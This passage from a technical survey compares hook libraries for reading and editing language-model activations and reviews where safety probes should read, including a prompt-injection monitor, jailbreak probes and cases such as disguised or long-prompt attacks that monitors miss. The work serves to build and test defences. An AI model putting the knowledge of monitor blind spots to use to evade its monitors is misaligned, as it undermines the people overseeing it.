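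In its description of *nnsight* release 0.8.4, NDIF also tells users to write interventions in the order they happen. The release accepts any PyTorch model and includes wrappers for Hugging Face models, image-generating diffusion models and vLLM.

NNsight also reaches past the boundaries of modules. A feature named `source` rewrites a module's `forward` function so that hooks can reach the operations inside it. The user first prints the source of, say, GPT-2's attention block, and sees the code with a label beside each operation. One of the labels is `attention_interface_0`, which marks the call that computes attention. The user can then read that call's output with a line such as

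```python
attn.source.attention_interface_0.output.save()
```

With the same feature, a user could attach a hook to the ReLU in the small network from the first section without adding a HookPoint to the model's code.

The labels are less stable than names chosen by a designer, because they come from the wording of the code and the number of times a call appears. An author who renames a function or adds another call can change the labels without changing what the model computes.

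### Editing the graph or the model

#### graphpatch

The library graphpatch is organized around a model's operations more than its modules. It traces a PyTorch model automatically and builds a graph in PyTorch's `torch.fx` format, with a named node for each operation. The user then chooses a node and a change to make there. For example, a user can set Llama's score for the token "Paris" to zero at the node `lm_head.output`. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower, located in", the model then continues with "the heart of the French capital".

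A module hook could have made that change too, because `lm_head` is a module. The graph is more useful for values between modules, such as the product inside a gated feed-forward block. A module hook can sometimes read such a value as the input of the next module. Changing it is harder if several later operations use it, because the user has to change each one's input, and each must be a module. In the graph, the user changes the value once and every later operation receives the new version.

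Attaching hooks anywhere in this way depends on the tracer capturing the model's computation correctly. The user also has to find the right node in a graph much longer than the list of modules, and may have to read the model's code to tell what each node holds.

For researchers who only need to read a model's internal values, not change them, the TorchLens package (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2023) records the result of every operation in a PyTorch model's forward pass, whether or not the operation belongs to a module. It also draws the full graph of these operations, which can help a researcher decide where to look more closely.

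#### Penzai

Penzai, a library for JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, doesn't use hooks. JAX programs transform pure functions, whose results depend only on their inputs. Hooks fit poorly into this style because attaching one changes the program's state from outside the function.

A Penzai model is instead a data structure that users can edit. Each step of the forward pass, down to adding a bias or applying an attention mask, is a separate part of it. To read the attention weights, a user selects every softmax (the step that turns attention scores into weights) inside every attention block and inserts a layer after each. Penzai returns an edited copy of the model and leaves the original unchanged, so no forgotten hook can affect a later run.

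Johnson argues that this allows edits that are difficult to make with hooks. In one case, he replaces a feed-forward block with a linear approximation, which is easier to analyse. An ordinary forward hook can replace the block's output, but the original block still runs first.

Penzai's users can insert code almost anywhere in a model, but somebody first has to write the model in Penzai's components. The library includes a general transformer that can load Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, while other architectures need more work. Users therefore study a reimplementation of the model, as users of early TransformerLens did.

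### vLLM Hook and deployed models

vLLM Hook, an open-source plug-in from IBM, brings configurable hooks into a serving engine. Ko and colleagues argue that companies need them because problems often appear after a model is already in use. Taking the model offline to retrain it would interrupt every service that depends on it, whereas a monitor or a correction to its activations leaves the weights alone.

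The plug-in separates collecting activations from interpreting them. A worker runs inside vLLM and reads or changes activations during the forward pass. An analyzer computes a result, such as a risk score, from what the worker saved. A configuration file specifies which layers, heads and tokens both use.

Ko and colleagues call reading "passive programming" and intervention "active programming". The prompt injection monitor is passive, and it works as follows:

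1. The configuration file lists the 41 heads and asks for queries at the last token only.
2. As vLLM processes the prompt, the worker saves the queries and keys it needs.
3. The analyzer recomputes the attention weights of the chosen heads from them.
4. It compares the attention that goes to the developer's instructions with the attention that goes to the instructions and the user's text together.
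5. A low score means that the heads have turned away from the instructions, which is a sign of a possible attack.

Active programming needs no analyzer. In the plug-in's steering example, the worker adds a vector to the hidden states of chosen layers to make the model follow instructions more closely. The file specifies the layers, the vector and the strength, and a user can override these settings for a single request.

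The same parts support other monitors. One reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and estimates the risk that an agent's next action will follow an instruction planted in a tool's result. The hidden state is available before the agent acts, so an operator could use the estimate to stop the action. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the documentation for the earlier version 0, operators can also choose to return captured activations to the calling program, place them in shared memory or write them to disk.

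vLLM Hook is less flexible in its fastest form. By default, version 1 builds the worker's operation into the engine's CUDA graphs and copies activations into buffers that it has set aside for each layer. The plug-in comes with workers for hidden states, for queries and keys, and for steering. A worker can also attach PyTorch forward hooks to selected modules, but these run only in eager mode. A developer who needs a different value and wants to keep CUDA graphs therefore has to write a worker that supports them.

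Ko and colleagues expect developers to find the activations that matter by first using the model outside vLLM. Developers then list those activations in the configuration file and load it into the engine. Ko and colleagues recommend keeping the list short because each extra hook can slow the engine or use more memory. Someone building a monitor this way needs the freedom to attach hooks anywhere during the research, but needs much less of that freedom afterwards.

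### Living with each model's own names

The main objection to flexible hooks is that users have to work with the names and structure of whatever code they attach to. Johnson lists locating an activation among the common difficulties of intervention tools, since conventions differ between libraries and between models. Hooks that attach to any operation make the search longer, because users can mistake more places for the right one.

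NNsight's instructions also had to change when a layer's output went from a tuple to a plain tensor, the kind of change that broke experiments on Llama and Qwen. To zero a GPT-2 layer's output, the code in the description of release 0.6.2 modifies `output[0]`, while the code for release 0.8.4 modifies `output` directly. On a plain tensor, the old code zeroes only the first prompt's output, so a quick test with one prompt would pass, but a batch of ten would have nine prompts left unchanged.

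Advocates reply that a library can add standard names on top of flexible hooks, as nnterp does for NNsight, while its users can still reach everything underneath. This is a good answer for common places such as the output of a layer. Until the standard names cover a new architecture, researchers can use the model's own names.

Adding names doesn't help with the unusual places that justify flexible hooks. A researcher who attaches a hook to an unnamed operation still has to read the model's code to learn what the value means, and check it again after every update.

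## The case for choosing places freely and fixing them before deployment

A library can have fixed names and fixed tests and still let its users attach hooks to any operation. A serving engine can accept a hook point anywhere in the model, provided the operator chooses it before the engine starts. Dumas argues that researchers can have a convenient interface without giving up the original model code, and presents nnterp as a demonstration.

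Tools that combine free choice with fixed elements do so in two ways. nnterp and TransformerBridge, the newer part of TransformerLens, put standard names over Hugging Face's own code, and users can still add or remove hooks at any time. DMI-Lib, the only one of these tools that freezes anything for deployment, lets a developer put a hook point anywhere in the model's code but installs it before the engine records its CUDA graphs. Standard names matter here because a monitor's developers have to identify a place reliably before they can freeze it.

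### Standard names over the original code

#### nnterp

nnterp loads a Hugging Face model through NNsight and renames its modules. The standard names are close to Llama's. A model has a list of `layers`, each containing a `self_attn` and an `mlp` (the feed-forward block), followed by a final normalisation step called `ln_final` and an `lm_head` that produces the logits. For GPT-2, the library turns `transformer.h` into `layers`, `attn` into `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` into `ln_final`. Llama needs little more than a move from `model.layers` to `layers`. The original names keep working, and so do NNsight's other features.

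Renaming a module doesn't change what it returns, so nnterp adds accessors such as `layers_output` and `mlps_output`, which always return a tensor. They also work for changes: when a user assigns a new value, the accessor replaces the tensor and deals with any tuple around it. The following experiment adds the output of layer 3 to the output of layer 10:

```python
model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")
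with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    early = model.layers_output[3]
    late = model.layers_output[10]
    model.layers_output[10] = late + early
    result = model.logits.save()
```

Only the first line has to change for a Llama or Gemma model. If Hugging Face changes what a layer returns, nnterp's maintainers may have to fix the accessor, but users don't have to change their experiments.

In nnterp, `model.attention_probabilities[5]` gives the attention weights in layer 5, which are the result of an operation partway through Hugging Face's attention code rather than the output of a module. nnterp reaches them with NNsight's `source` feature, so someone has to find the right line in each architecture's code. Dumas warns that the name may stop working if a new Hugging Face release renames a variable. A maintainer would then have to update nnterp so that users can keep using the same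 name.

If nnterp doesn't recognise a model, the researcher can supply the missing names in a short configuration, for example by stating that the layers are at `custom_layers`.

Dumas's paper gives the number of architecture families the library covers as 16 in the abstract and introduction but 21 in a later section, which refers to a list of tested models with 26 entries. Some entries are variants of the same architecture, such as BLOOM with and without the part that predicts the next token, so the total depends on what counts as a family. The list is the safest guide. Support for attention weights is unfinished for four of its entries, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

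nnterp also has few names within each layer. They cover the inputs and outputs of layers, attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, but not queries, keys, values or neuron activations. The package page for nnterp 1.3.0 still lists access to queries, keys and values among the features Dumas would like contributors to add. Until then, users can reach them through NNsight, under whatever names the model's own code uses.

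#### TransformerBridge

TransformerBridge, which TransformerLens now recommends for all new work, has many more hook names. The adapter for each architecture matches the model's modules to a few general kinds of component, such as attention blocks and normalisation steps. The bridge then registers hook points on these components, usually a `hook_in` for the input and a `hook_out` for the output.

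A hook's name is therefore its path through the model. The queries in layer 5 are at `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` because they are the output of the component `q` in that layer's attention block. TransformerLens calls this style "architecture-native", unlike the older names, which were the same across architectures.

A hook point's name can follow a model's structure and still help researchers compare models. GPT-2, for example, computes queries, keys and values with one matrix multiplication, so no module in its code returns the queries separately. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the bridge puts a hook point, `attn.qkv.hook_out`, on the combined output and also splits that output so that users can attach hooks to each part. A researcher can then compare GPT-2's queries with those of a model that computes them separately.

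Older experiments use names such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_q`. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores these names, but by default it also adjusts the model's weights as HookedTransformer did.

| How the user loads the model | Name for the queries in layer 5 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| HookedTransformer | `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | Adjusted by default |
| TransformerBridge | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` | Hugging Face's |
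| TransformerBridge in compatibility mode | Both | Adjusted |
| The same, with `no_processing=True` | Both | Hugging Face's |

One adjustment subtracts an average from the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the entries of each contribution sum to zero. An attention block that would have added [3, 1] to the stream then adds [1, -1]. The model's predictions don't change if its normalisation step subtracts the average anyway. But a probe with weights [1, 0] and a threshold of 2 would score 3 on the original contribution and 1 on the adjusted one, so it would flag only the original. A team that trains a probe in compatibility mode and then deploys it on a model with unadjusted weights could therefore get wrong results even with the right hook point.

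TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends adjusted weights for some analyses, such as tracing how each layer contributes to a particular logit, and unadjusted weights for matching Hugging Face's outputs. Users must reload the model to undo the adjustment. Developers of monitors should usually leave the weights unadjusted and set `no_processing=True` if they need the old names.

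Even in compatibility mode, some names refer to different activations, or are missing, depending on the architecture. `blocks.5.hook_attn_in` normally refers to the residual stream before the normalisation step that precedes attention. In OLMo 2, which normalises at a different point in the layer, it refers to the residual stream after attention. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models store keys and values in a compressed form that doesn't split cleanly, so the bridge leaves out the names for the separate inputs to queries, keys and values.

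#### Keeping the names correct

nnterp and TransformerBridge both depend on code that Hugging Face can change at any time. nnterp warns users when nobody has tested it with their versions of NNsight and the Transformers library. TransformerLens's old names also have a "real maintenance cost", according to Larson.

nnterp's automated tests can still miss a name that refers to the wrong value. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* explains that a model might transform the attention weights again after the point where nnterp reads them. The weights would have the right shape and sum to 1, yet they wouldn't be the ones the model goes on to use. The documentation advises users to print the surrounding code and check.

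TransformerLens's documentation has an error of this kind. It lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` as the residual stream after attention, and a few lines later as the output of the attention block. In the equations from the first section, these are *x*_mid and attention(*X*), which differ by the incoming vector *x*. The mistake may be only in the documentation, but a developer who relied on the wrong line would train a probe on the wrong quantity. Both quantities have the same shape, so a shape check wouldn't reveal the mistake.

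Tests also depend on assumptions about the models being tested. According to the TransformerLens project page, the main test suite for adapters doesn't cover Mamba, an architecture without attention, because the suite is written for transformer-like hook names and layers. The maintainers wrote 81 separate tests for Mamba models.

Using Hugging Face's code directly also gives the library less control. A researcher who changes an activation in layer 20 may want to rerun only the layers after it. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the bridge can't start partway through because Hugging Face's code runs the loop over the layers. Avoiding this would require patching that code, and the patch could break with each new version.

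### Installing hook points before the engine records its graphs

Good names help developers find a place, but an ordinary Python hook there won't run during CUDA graph replay. DMI-Lib solves this by including the hook in what the engine records.

Adding a new hook point takes two lines in the model's code. In the small network from the first section, with the numbers that identify each point left out, it would look like this:

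```python
def __init__(self):
    super().__init__()
    self.double = Double()
    self.hook_pre = HookPoint()            # new

def forward(self, x):
    pre = self.double(x)
    pre = self.hook_pre(pre)               # new
    return torch.relu(pre).sum()
```

This looks almost the same as the TransformerLens version, but a TransformerLens HookPoint runs whatever Python functions the user has attached, while DMI-Lib's calls a custom operator that Yu and colleagues wrote in CUDA and registered with PyTorch. The operator launches a kernel that copies [2, -4] into a separate buffer on the GPU, and the HookPoint then passes the original tensor to the ReLU.

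In vLLM, the process goes as follows:

1. The operator selects the hook points to enable.
2. As vLLM loads the model, DMI-Lib installs them.
3. vLLM records its CUDA graphs, including a copy kernel for every enabled point.
4. Before each step of serving, DMI-Lib writes down which requests and tokens are in the batch.
5. vLLM replays the graph, and the copies arrive in the buffer in the same order every time.
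6. A separate thread on the CPU collects the copies and matches them with the notes.

The fixed order lets DMI-Lib work without Python at the hook itself. Unlike a Python hook, a recorded kernel can't look up the current request when it runs. But because the points that will fire and their order are known in advance, DMI-Lib can prepare the labels before the step and attach them afterwards.

A disabled HookPoint returns its input without giving the GPU any work, so it adds nothing to the recorded graph. Developers can therefore leave HookPoints in many parts of the model's code, and only those enabled at the start add overhead. However, the operator cannot enable a disabled point while the model is serving, because the graph has no copy kernel for it. The operator can still change which requests DMI-Lib copies, since the kernels read that choice from memory at each step.

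One of Yu and colleagues' demonstrations shows how developers might search a model broadly before choosing a few places to monitor. They recorded the attention weights of all 448 heads in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, while it processed a sentence containing the names John and Mary, with John appearing twice. They then searched the results and found a head in layer 2 that attends from a repeated name back to its first occurrence. If a monitor relied only on this head, its developers could leave the hook points disabled in the other 27 of the model's 28 layers.

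The example also shows a risk of searching too freely. Yu and colleagues had to run the model with a slower version of attention because the fast versions never store the attention weights. A team could build a good monitor on those weights and then find that its serving engine doesn't store them for a hook to copy. Developers who plan to fix a place need to check early that its values will be available in the engine they will use.

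#### The cost of a new place

Adding a place nobody has prepared means editing the model's code, reloading the model and recording new graphs. With the current version of DMI-Lib, vLLM must also recompile the model. DMI's project page includes an instruction to turn off vLLM's compile cache, which would otherwise let a restarted engine reuse compiled code.

The two-line figure also leaves out some of the work. Developers have to declare each model's hook points and describe the data they produce so that DMI-Lib can label the copies, and each serving engine needs its own integration. The project is still a research preview that works with Hugging Face and vLLM, and with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families. Yu and colleagues argue that the HookPoint can work in any engine that runs PyTorch model code, but they have built and tested it only in Hugging Face and vLLM.

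To move a probe to another layer, its developers have to collect new activations, train new weights, choose a new threshold and check how often the probe raises false alarms. Restarting the engine often adds little to this work, especially for a company that runs many copies of a model and can restart them in turn. Fixing the hook points before deployment makes the restart necessary, but it also lets the developers test the exact graph that will later serve users.

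The standard names don't yet carry over into this process. nnterp 1.3.0 doesn't support vLLM, and TransformerBridge wraps Hugging Face's code, so developers who find a place with either library still have to locate the same tensor in vLLM's version of the model. They can check the match by running the same prompts through both versions and comparing the activations, which should agree apart from small rounding differences.

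### Remaining objections

Supporters of a designed set would object that free placement loses the benefit of shared names. If a company adds its own hook point, no one else will know what the name refers to, so an outside auditor would have to read the model's code to find out what the monitor measures. Only the company's own team will have tested that point, and the team would have to move its edits into every new version of the engine's model code. These supporters could add that a good list rarely leaves anything out, and that its developers can extend it for everyone, as happened with Lin's engine for models with several residual streams.

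This is a strong argument for starting with the list. A company whose probe works on a standard hook point gains nothing by inventing a private one. But for the list to grow, somebody has to use an unlisted place before its value is clear. The freedom to add places is most useful in those cases, and a team that finds a valuable place can propose it for the shared list.

Supporters of fully flexible hooks have little reason to object to nnterp, since it keeps everything NNsight can reach available under its original name. They have more reason to object to freezing the set of points. Suppose attackers find a kind of request that the deployed probe misses but that a probe ten layers later would easily detect. With a frozen set, the operator can't look at the later layer until the engine restarts, and the activations from earlier requests are gone. DMI-Lib also only copies activations, so researchers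 can't use it to test what causes a behaviour, though its developers list steering among their plans.

An operator can reduce the first problem by rerunning suspicious requests on a second copy of the model that has flexible hooks and sits outside the serving system. This only works if the operator has kept the text of those requests, which privacy rules may prevent. It also takes extra GPUs, and the second copy has to match the deployed model closely enough for its activations to be reliable evidence of the deployed model's. An operator that can't meet these conditions has to guess in advance which additional places to record, and accept the overhead of copying the activations there on every request.

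## Which computations each approach can reach, and which ones monitors use

Flexible hooks are worth the extra work for a monitor's developers only if they reach activations that fixed instrumentation points leave out and probes perform better when they read those activations. Flexible hooks do reach more, although no hook can reach some values. There is good evidence that probes benefit from reading more layers and more tokens, and some evidence that they benefit from reading the attention and feed-forward blocks separately. There is very little evidence that they benefit from reading more unusual locations.

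### A product inside the feed-forward block

Llama and many other recent models use a gated feed-forward block, which has three matrices instead of two. The gate projection and the up projection each multiply the block's input. The model applies a nonlinear function to the gate projection's result, multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, and passes the product to the down projection. In Python, this can fit on one line:

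```python
return self.down_proj(self.act_fn(self.gate_proj(x)) * self.up_proj(x))
```

Suppose the gate values after the nonlinear function are [0.5, 2] and the up-projection values are [4, 1]. Their elementwise product is [0.5 × 4, 2 × 1] = [2, 2]. ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model's weights, needs this product. No module outputs it, because the code computes it with the `*` operator.

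A module hook can still read [2, 2] as the input of `down_proj`, and can replace it with, say, [2, 0]. If the code called a plain function instead of the `down_proj` module, a monitor could still record the outputs of `act_fn` and `up_proj` and multiply them. Changing the product would be more awkward. The researcher would have to set the up-projection values to [4, 0] to get [2, 0], and wherever a gate value is zero, that entry of the product would stay zero whatever the up-projection value.

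A hook point takes the product directly:

```python
h = self.hook_post(self.act_fn(self.gate_proj(x)) * self.up_proj(x))
return self.down_proj(h)
```

In TransformerLens, the user's function receives [2, 2] and can return a different value, such as [2, 0], while DMI-Lib only copies [2, 2]. Both kinds of hook point work regardless of how the code performs the next step.

NNsight's `source` feature works on the unmodified code. It labels function calls, and `*` isn't one, so the user would probably have to read [2, 2] as the input of the next call. That call can be to a plain function, which a module hook can't attach to.

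graphpatch's graph has a node for the multiplication itself, so the user can read or replace [2, 2] there. As with a hook point, one change reaches every later step that uses the product.

These differences are small for a monitor that only reads values. All four methods can obtain the product from the line of code above, but only if the model computes it as a separate array, which it doesn't do for every intermediate value.

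### Attention scores in fused kernels

A simple implementation of attention stores the score of every query against every key, uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights, and averages the tokens' value vectors with those weights. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each head stores a table of 8,192 × 8,192 scores, or about 67 million. At two bytes per score, the table takes 134 MB, and a layer with 16 heads needs 2.1 GB.

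FlashAttention and similar kernels avoid storing this table. They process the keys and values in small blocks, hold running totals in the GPU's on-chip memory, and write only the final average to main memory.

For example, suppose a token attends to two tokens whose scores have exponentials 1 and 3, and whose values are 10 and 2. The simple implementation stores the weights 0.25 and 0.75, then computes 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The fused kernel keeps two running totals, one of exponentials times values and one of exponentials. These are 10 and 1 after the first token, and 16 and 4 after the second. The kernel then divides 16 by 4 and writes the result, 4. (Real kernels also rescale the totals to prevent overflow.) It never writes the two weights, and nobody can recover them from the 4 because other weights and values could have produced the same average.

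Module hooks, hook points, source-level hooks and graph nodes all attach before or after an operation, so none of them can read attention scores or weights when a fused kernel computes all of attention as one operation. Yu and colleagues mark these values as inaccessible under two fused implementations, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, unless somebody modifies the kernel. *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by ProjectDMX, the project that develops DMI-Lib, reports the same limit for vLLM's own extraction feature.

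A researcher who wants the full table therefore has to switch to a slower attention implementation that stores it, which may also change the model's outputs slightly. A monitor that needs only a few weights can instead recompute them from the queries and keys, which still exist as ordinary arrays. vLLM Hook's prompt injection monitor does this for the last token's weights. On the 8,192-token prompt, this takes 8,192 scores per head instead of 67 million. The recomputed weights are a copy, so changing them would not affect the model.

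### What the existing tools cover

Yu and colleagues compared which activations several tools could extract in their tests of offline inference:

| Method | Hidden states | Logits | Queries, keys, values | Feed-forward activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's outputs | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| PyTorch hooks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NNsight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
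| DMI-Lib | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column probably includes points within a layer, such as the sum after attention, for which DMI-Lib has a separate hook point. Otherwise the first row would seem contradictory, because Hugging Face's hidden states are the residual stream between layers.

DMI-Lib has no advantage over PyTorch hooks or NNsight in this comparison, even though its developers, Yu and colleagues, chose the categories. They argue elsewhere that PyTorch hooks can't reach arbitrary values inside a module, but the categories are too broad to show this limitation. A column for values that no module receives or returns would have distinguished the tools. Their remaining arguments against the other flexible tools concern speed.

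Flexible tools can capture many more computations than a short designed list. ProjectDMX set vLLM's extraction feature to save every hidden state it offers for Qwen3-4B, a total of 37 tensors per request. DMI-Lib's fullest setting for vLLM made about 438 captures in each forward pass and collected about 13 times as many numbers per token. The additional captures included queries, keys and values, and the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward blocks and normalisation steps.

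Thirteen times as many numbers doesn't mean thirteen times as much information for a probe, because some of the numbers can be redundant. In a standard transformer, a query is a matrix times the normalised residual stream, sometimes with a further adjustment. Without that adjustment, any linear probe on the query could be replaced by a linear probe on the normalised residual stream that gives identical scores. The same isn't true of neuron activations, which come after a nonlinear function, or of attention outputs, which contain information from other tokens.

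### Routers and running states

Much less is known about which computations each approach can reach in other architectures. Yu and colleagues say that mixture-of-experts models and newer sequence-processing blocks have made architectures more diverse, but they tested only dense transformers, in which every token uses all the parameters.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. If the router is a module, an ordinary hook can read its scores. The experts are harder to monitor. If the router sends the first and third tokens of a prompt to expert 2, a hook on that expert receives two rows, and matching them to their tokens requires the router's choices. An engine may also run all the experts in one fused kernel, which would put their inner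 values out of reach for the same reason as attention scores.

Monitors can read the residual stream around a mixture-of-experts layer without special difficulty. vLLM-Lens's developers ran lie-detection probes on the residual streams of two mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

State-space models such as Mamba keep a state that they update at each token. A fast implementation can do this inside one kernel without storing the state after every token, so a hook might capture only the block's output. TransformerLens's separate tests for Mamba don't show which internal values a hook could reach in a serving engine.

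### Where monitors read

The best-documented monitors need access to few of the computations that these approaches can reach. Kramár and colleagues describe the work behind the Google probes from the first section, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the work behind the Anthropic probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) is an academic study of probes that detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical advice.

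| Study | Model | Place within the layer | Layers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Residual stream | One, near the middle | The whole prompt |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | "Intermediate activations" | All, in the main tests | Each token as the reply streams |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Residual stream, before normalisation | Layer 31 of 80 | The whole conversation, in the best probes |

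#### Gemini

Kramár and colleagues kept the probe's reading location fixed and changed how it combined readings from different tokens. Their test error is a weighted average of false alarms and missed attacks, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt had an error of 6.18% and missed 99.13% of attacks placed in very long prompts. The probe they selected takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest result. Its error was 2.64%, and it missed 3.03% of the long-prompt attacks.

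For example, if ten neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average over the whole prompt is 0.05, which is unlikely to pass any useful threshold. The highest average over ten neighbouring tokens is 5.

The selected probe's error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which was 2.04% when the researchers prompted it to classify the same requests. However, the probe still missed 42.46% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Readings from other places in the model might help catch those attacks, but the main experiments didn't test this because they all used one layer.

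#### Claude

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector per token. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the model's safeguards. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

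The production version's probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5. During the shadow deployment in December 2025, it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the full system and found one serious vulnerability. That result is weak evidence about the choice of activations because it also depends on the second-stage classifier.

The term "intermediate activations" does not specify which values the probe takes from each layer. The probe's design calls for reading from the same place in every layer, so a fixed set of instrumentation points can supply the values if it includes a named point for that place.

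#### Llama

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 by cross-validation, repeatedly training on different parts of the data and testing on the rest. Probes that combined all tokens did best, and one that read only the last token did consistently badly. Simple averaging worked nearly as well as more elaborate methods, unlike in the Gemini tests. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that every token can matter when measuring how much is at stake, whereas an attack may occupy a tiny part of a very long prompt.

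At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model tested as a monitor caught 55%. The paper therefore recommends the probe as a first filter rather than the only check.

Monitors still commonly use the residual stream. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a study of how to move probes between models, averages the residual stream over the reply's tokens at each layer.

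### More layers and tokens

Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, measured how much a probe gains from reading more layers and tokens. Their probes use features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that turn a residual stream vector into a much longer list of features. Only a few are active at once, and people can describe many of the features in words.

GateWatch turns each feature into a yes-or-no value and combines a few of them with logic gates such as AND and OR. For example, its rule for sorting support tickets between the IT and human resources departments is a single OR gate over one feature from layer 9 and another from layer 41. A rule can use whether a feature is active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice.

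Spanioli and David tested these probes on 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, a model with 42 layers. They compared them with a probe that could use all 16,384 features of one autoencoder, and with probes on the raw activations:

| Probe | Layers | Tokens | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | 20 | Last | 83.84% |
| All 16,384 features | 20 | Last | 81.66% |
| Rule with up to five gates | 20 | Last | 74.02% |
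| Rule with up to five gates | All 42 | All | 80.49% |

With equal access, the five-gate rules trailed the full autoencoder probe by 7.64 points. When the rules could read all layers and tokens, the gap fell to 1.17 points, which was not statistically significant on 24 tasks.

Averaged over five versions of the method, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 77.1% when the rules could use every layer, and to 79.3% when they could also use every token. The features used in the rules came from 40 of the 42 layers. Only 2.7% came from layer 20, the layer that the other probes had to use, while 64% came from layers 15 to 26.

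This is good evidence that a small rule benefits from a wide choice of layers and tokens, but weaker evidence that a larger probe would benefit as much, because Spanioli and David gave the larger probes only layer 20 and the last token. Even so, the best probe on raw activations beat the rules that could read everything. The tasks were also benchmarks such as spam and sentiment detection, so results on them may not predict how well a monitor detects misuse in live traffic.

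Every feature came from the residual stream, so the results don't show a need for unusual hook points. The rules read the stream at the same point in up to 42 layers, and a predefined set of hook points with one name per layer, such as vLLM-Lens's, covers all of these reads. Reading every token requires only that the hook at each of these points run on every prefill and decode step. Spanioli and David did this inside vLLM with little loss of speed.

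The rules did worst on tasks that depend on how sentences relate to each other, such as recognising a paraphrase. On average, they scored 5.58 points below the full autoencoder probe on these tasks and 2.57 points above it on tasks about the content of a text. Attention blocks carry information between tokens, so their activations would be worth testing on the tasks about how sentences relate.

### Comparing places inside a layer

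The strongest evidence against relying on the residual stream comes from *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the leading contributors to Anthropic's monitor. He, Sel and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from all layers at every token to detect requests related to biological and chemical weapons. They compared the residual stream with the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks.

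Their measure is a version of AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful conversation a higher score than a random harmless one. The version they use gives more weight to performance at low false-alarm rates, where a deployed monitor has to operate. The table shows how far the best alternative beat the residual stream, in percentage points:

| Model | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|
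| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 (attention) | 12.0 (feed-forward) |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.6 (feed-forward) | 6.6 (feed-forward) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.4 (attention) | 10.9 (feed-forward) |

On the chemical tests, He and colleagues' new way of combining tokens beat Cunningham and colleagues' method by 4.0 points on Llama, 7.9 on Qwen and 1.6 on Gemma. Moving the probe to another place gained more than this on Llama and Gemma.

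The biological results are less certain because a gap of 1.5 points could be mostly chance. In a separate comparison on the chemical data, repeated runs of the same method on Llama had standard deviations of up to 2.8 points. All three models are also small by current standards.

A probe that reads the residual stream only between layers can miss something that a block's output shows, because the contributions of two blocks can cancel. Suppose one entry of the stream is 7 when it enters a layer, the attention block adds 2, and the feed-forward block subtracts 2. The probe reads 7 both before and after the layer, while a probe on either block's output gets that block's contribution. A probe that also read the stream after attention would get the 9 in between, and both contributions could be recovered by subtraction. The results of He and colleagues don't show whether this cancellation explains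 the gap or whether the separate outputs are just easier to train on.

Other studies find smaller differences, or the opposite result. *HalluTracer* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer will be true before the model writes it. Its probes on a selected attention head and on the residual stream scored within 0.005 of each other on two datasets, and the residual stream probe did better on the third. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, were most accurate in the middle layers whether they read attention heads, feed-forward outputs or the residual stream.

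Detectors based on attention weights have done worse than residual-stream probes at finding hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements). On two sets of news articles, a linear probe in *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) beat the attention-based detector Lookback Lens by 5 to 8 points on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. On a dataset of stories with logical contradictions, the probe scored 0.75 and Lookback Lens scored 0.48. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) also found that hidden-state probes outperformed a measure of how widely attention spreads over the text.

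These comparisons put attention at somewhat of a disadvantage, because both detectors reduce the attention weights to a few summary numbers while the probes use whole vectors. Still, they suggest that a team should try the residual stream before giving up fused attention for a hallucination monitor.

The locations that did best in He and colleagues' tests were the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. In most implementations these blocks are modules, so a forward hook can read their outputs, and TransformerLens and nnterp already have names for them. vLLM's extraction feature and vLLM-Lens don't offer these outputs, so a team using either for a chemical weapons monitor might lose several points of accuracy. The best location also varied with the model and the subject, so developers should test all three before they commit to one. He and colleagues didn't test values deeper inside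 a block, such as the gated product, so whether those would improve a monitor is an open question.

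## Whether attaching a monitor changes the model

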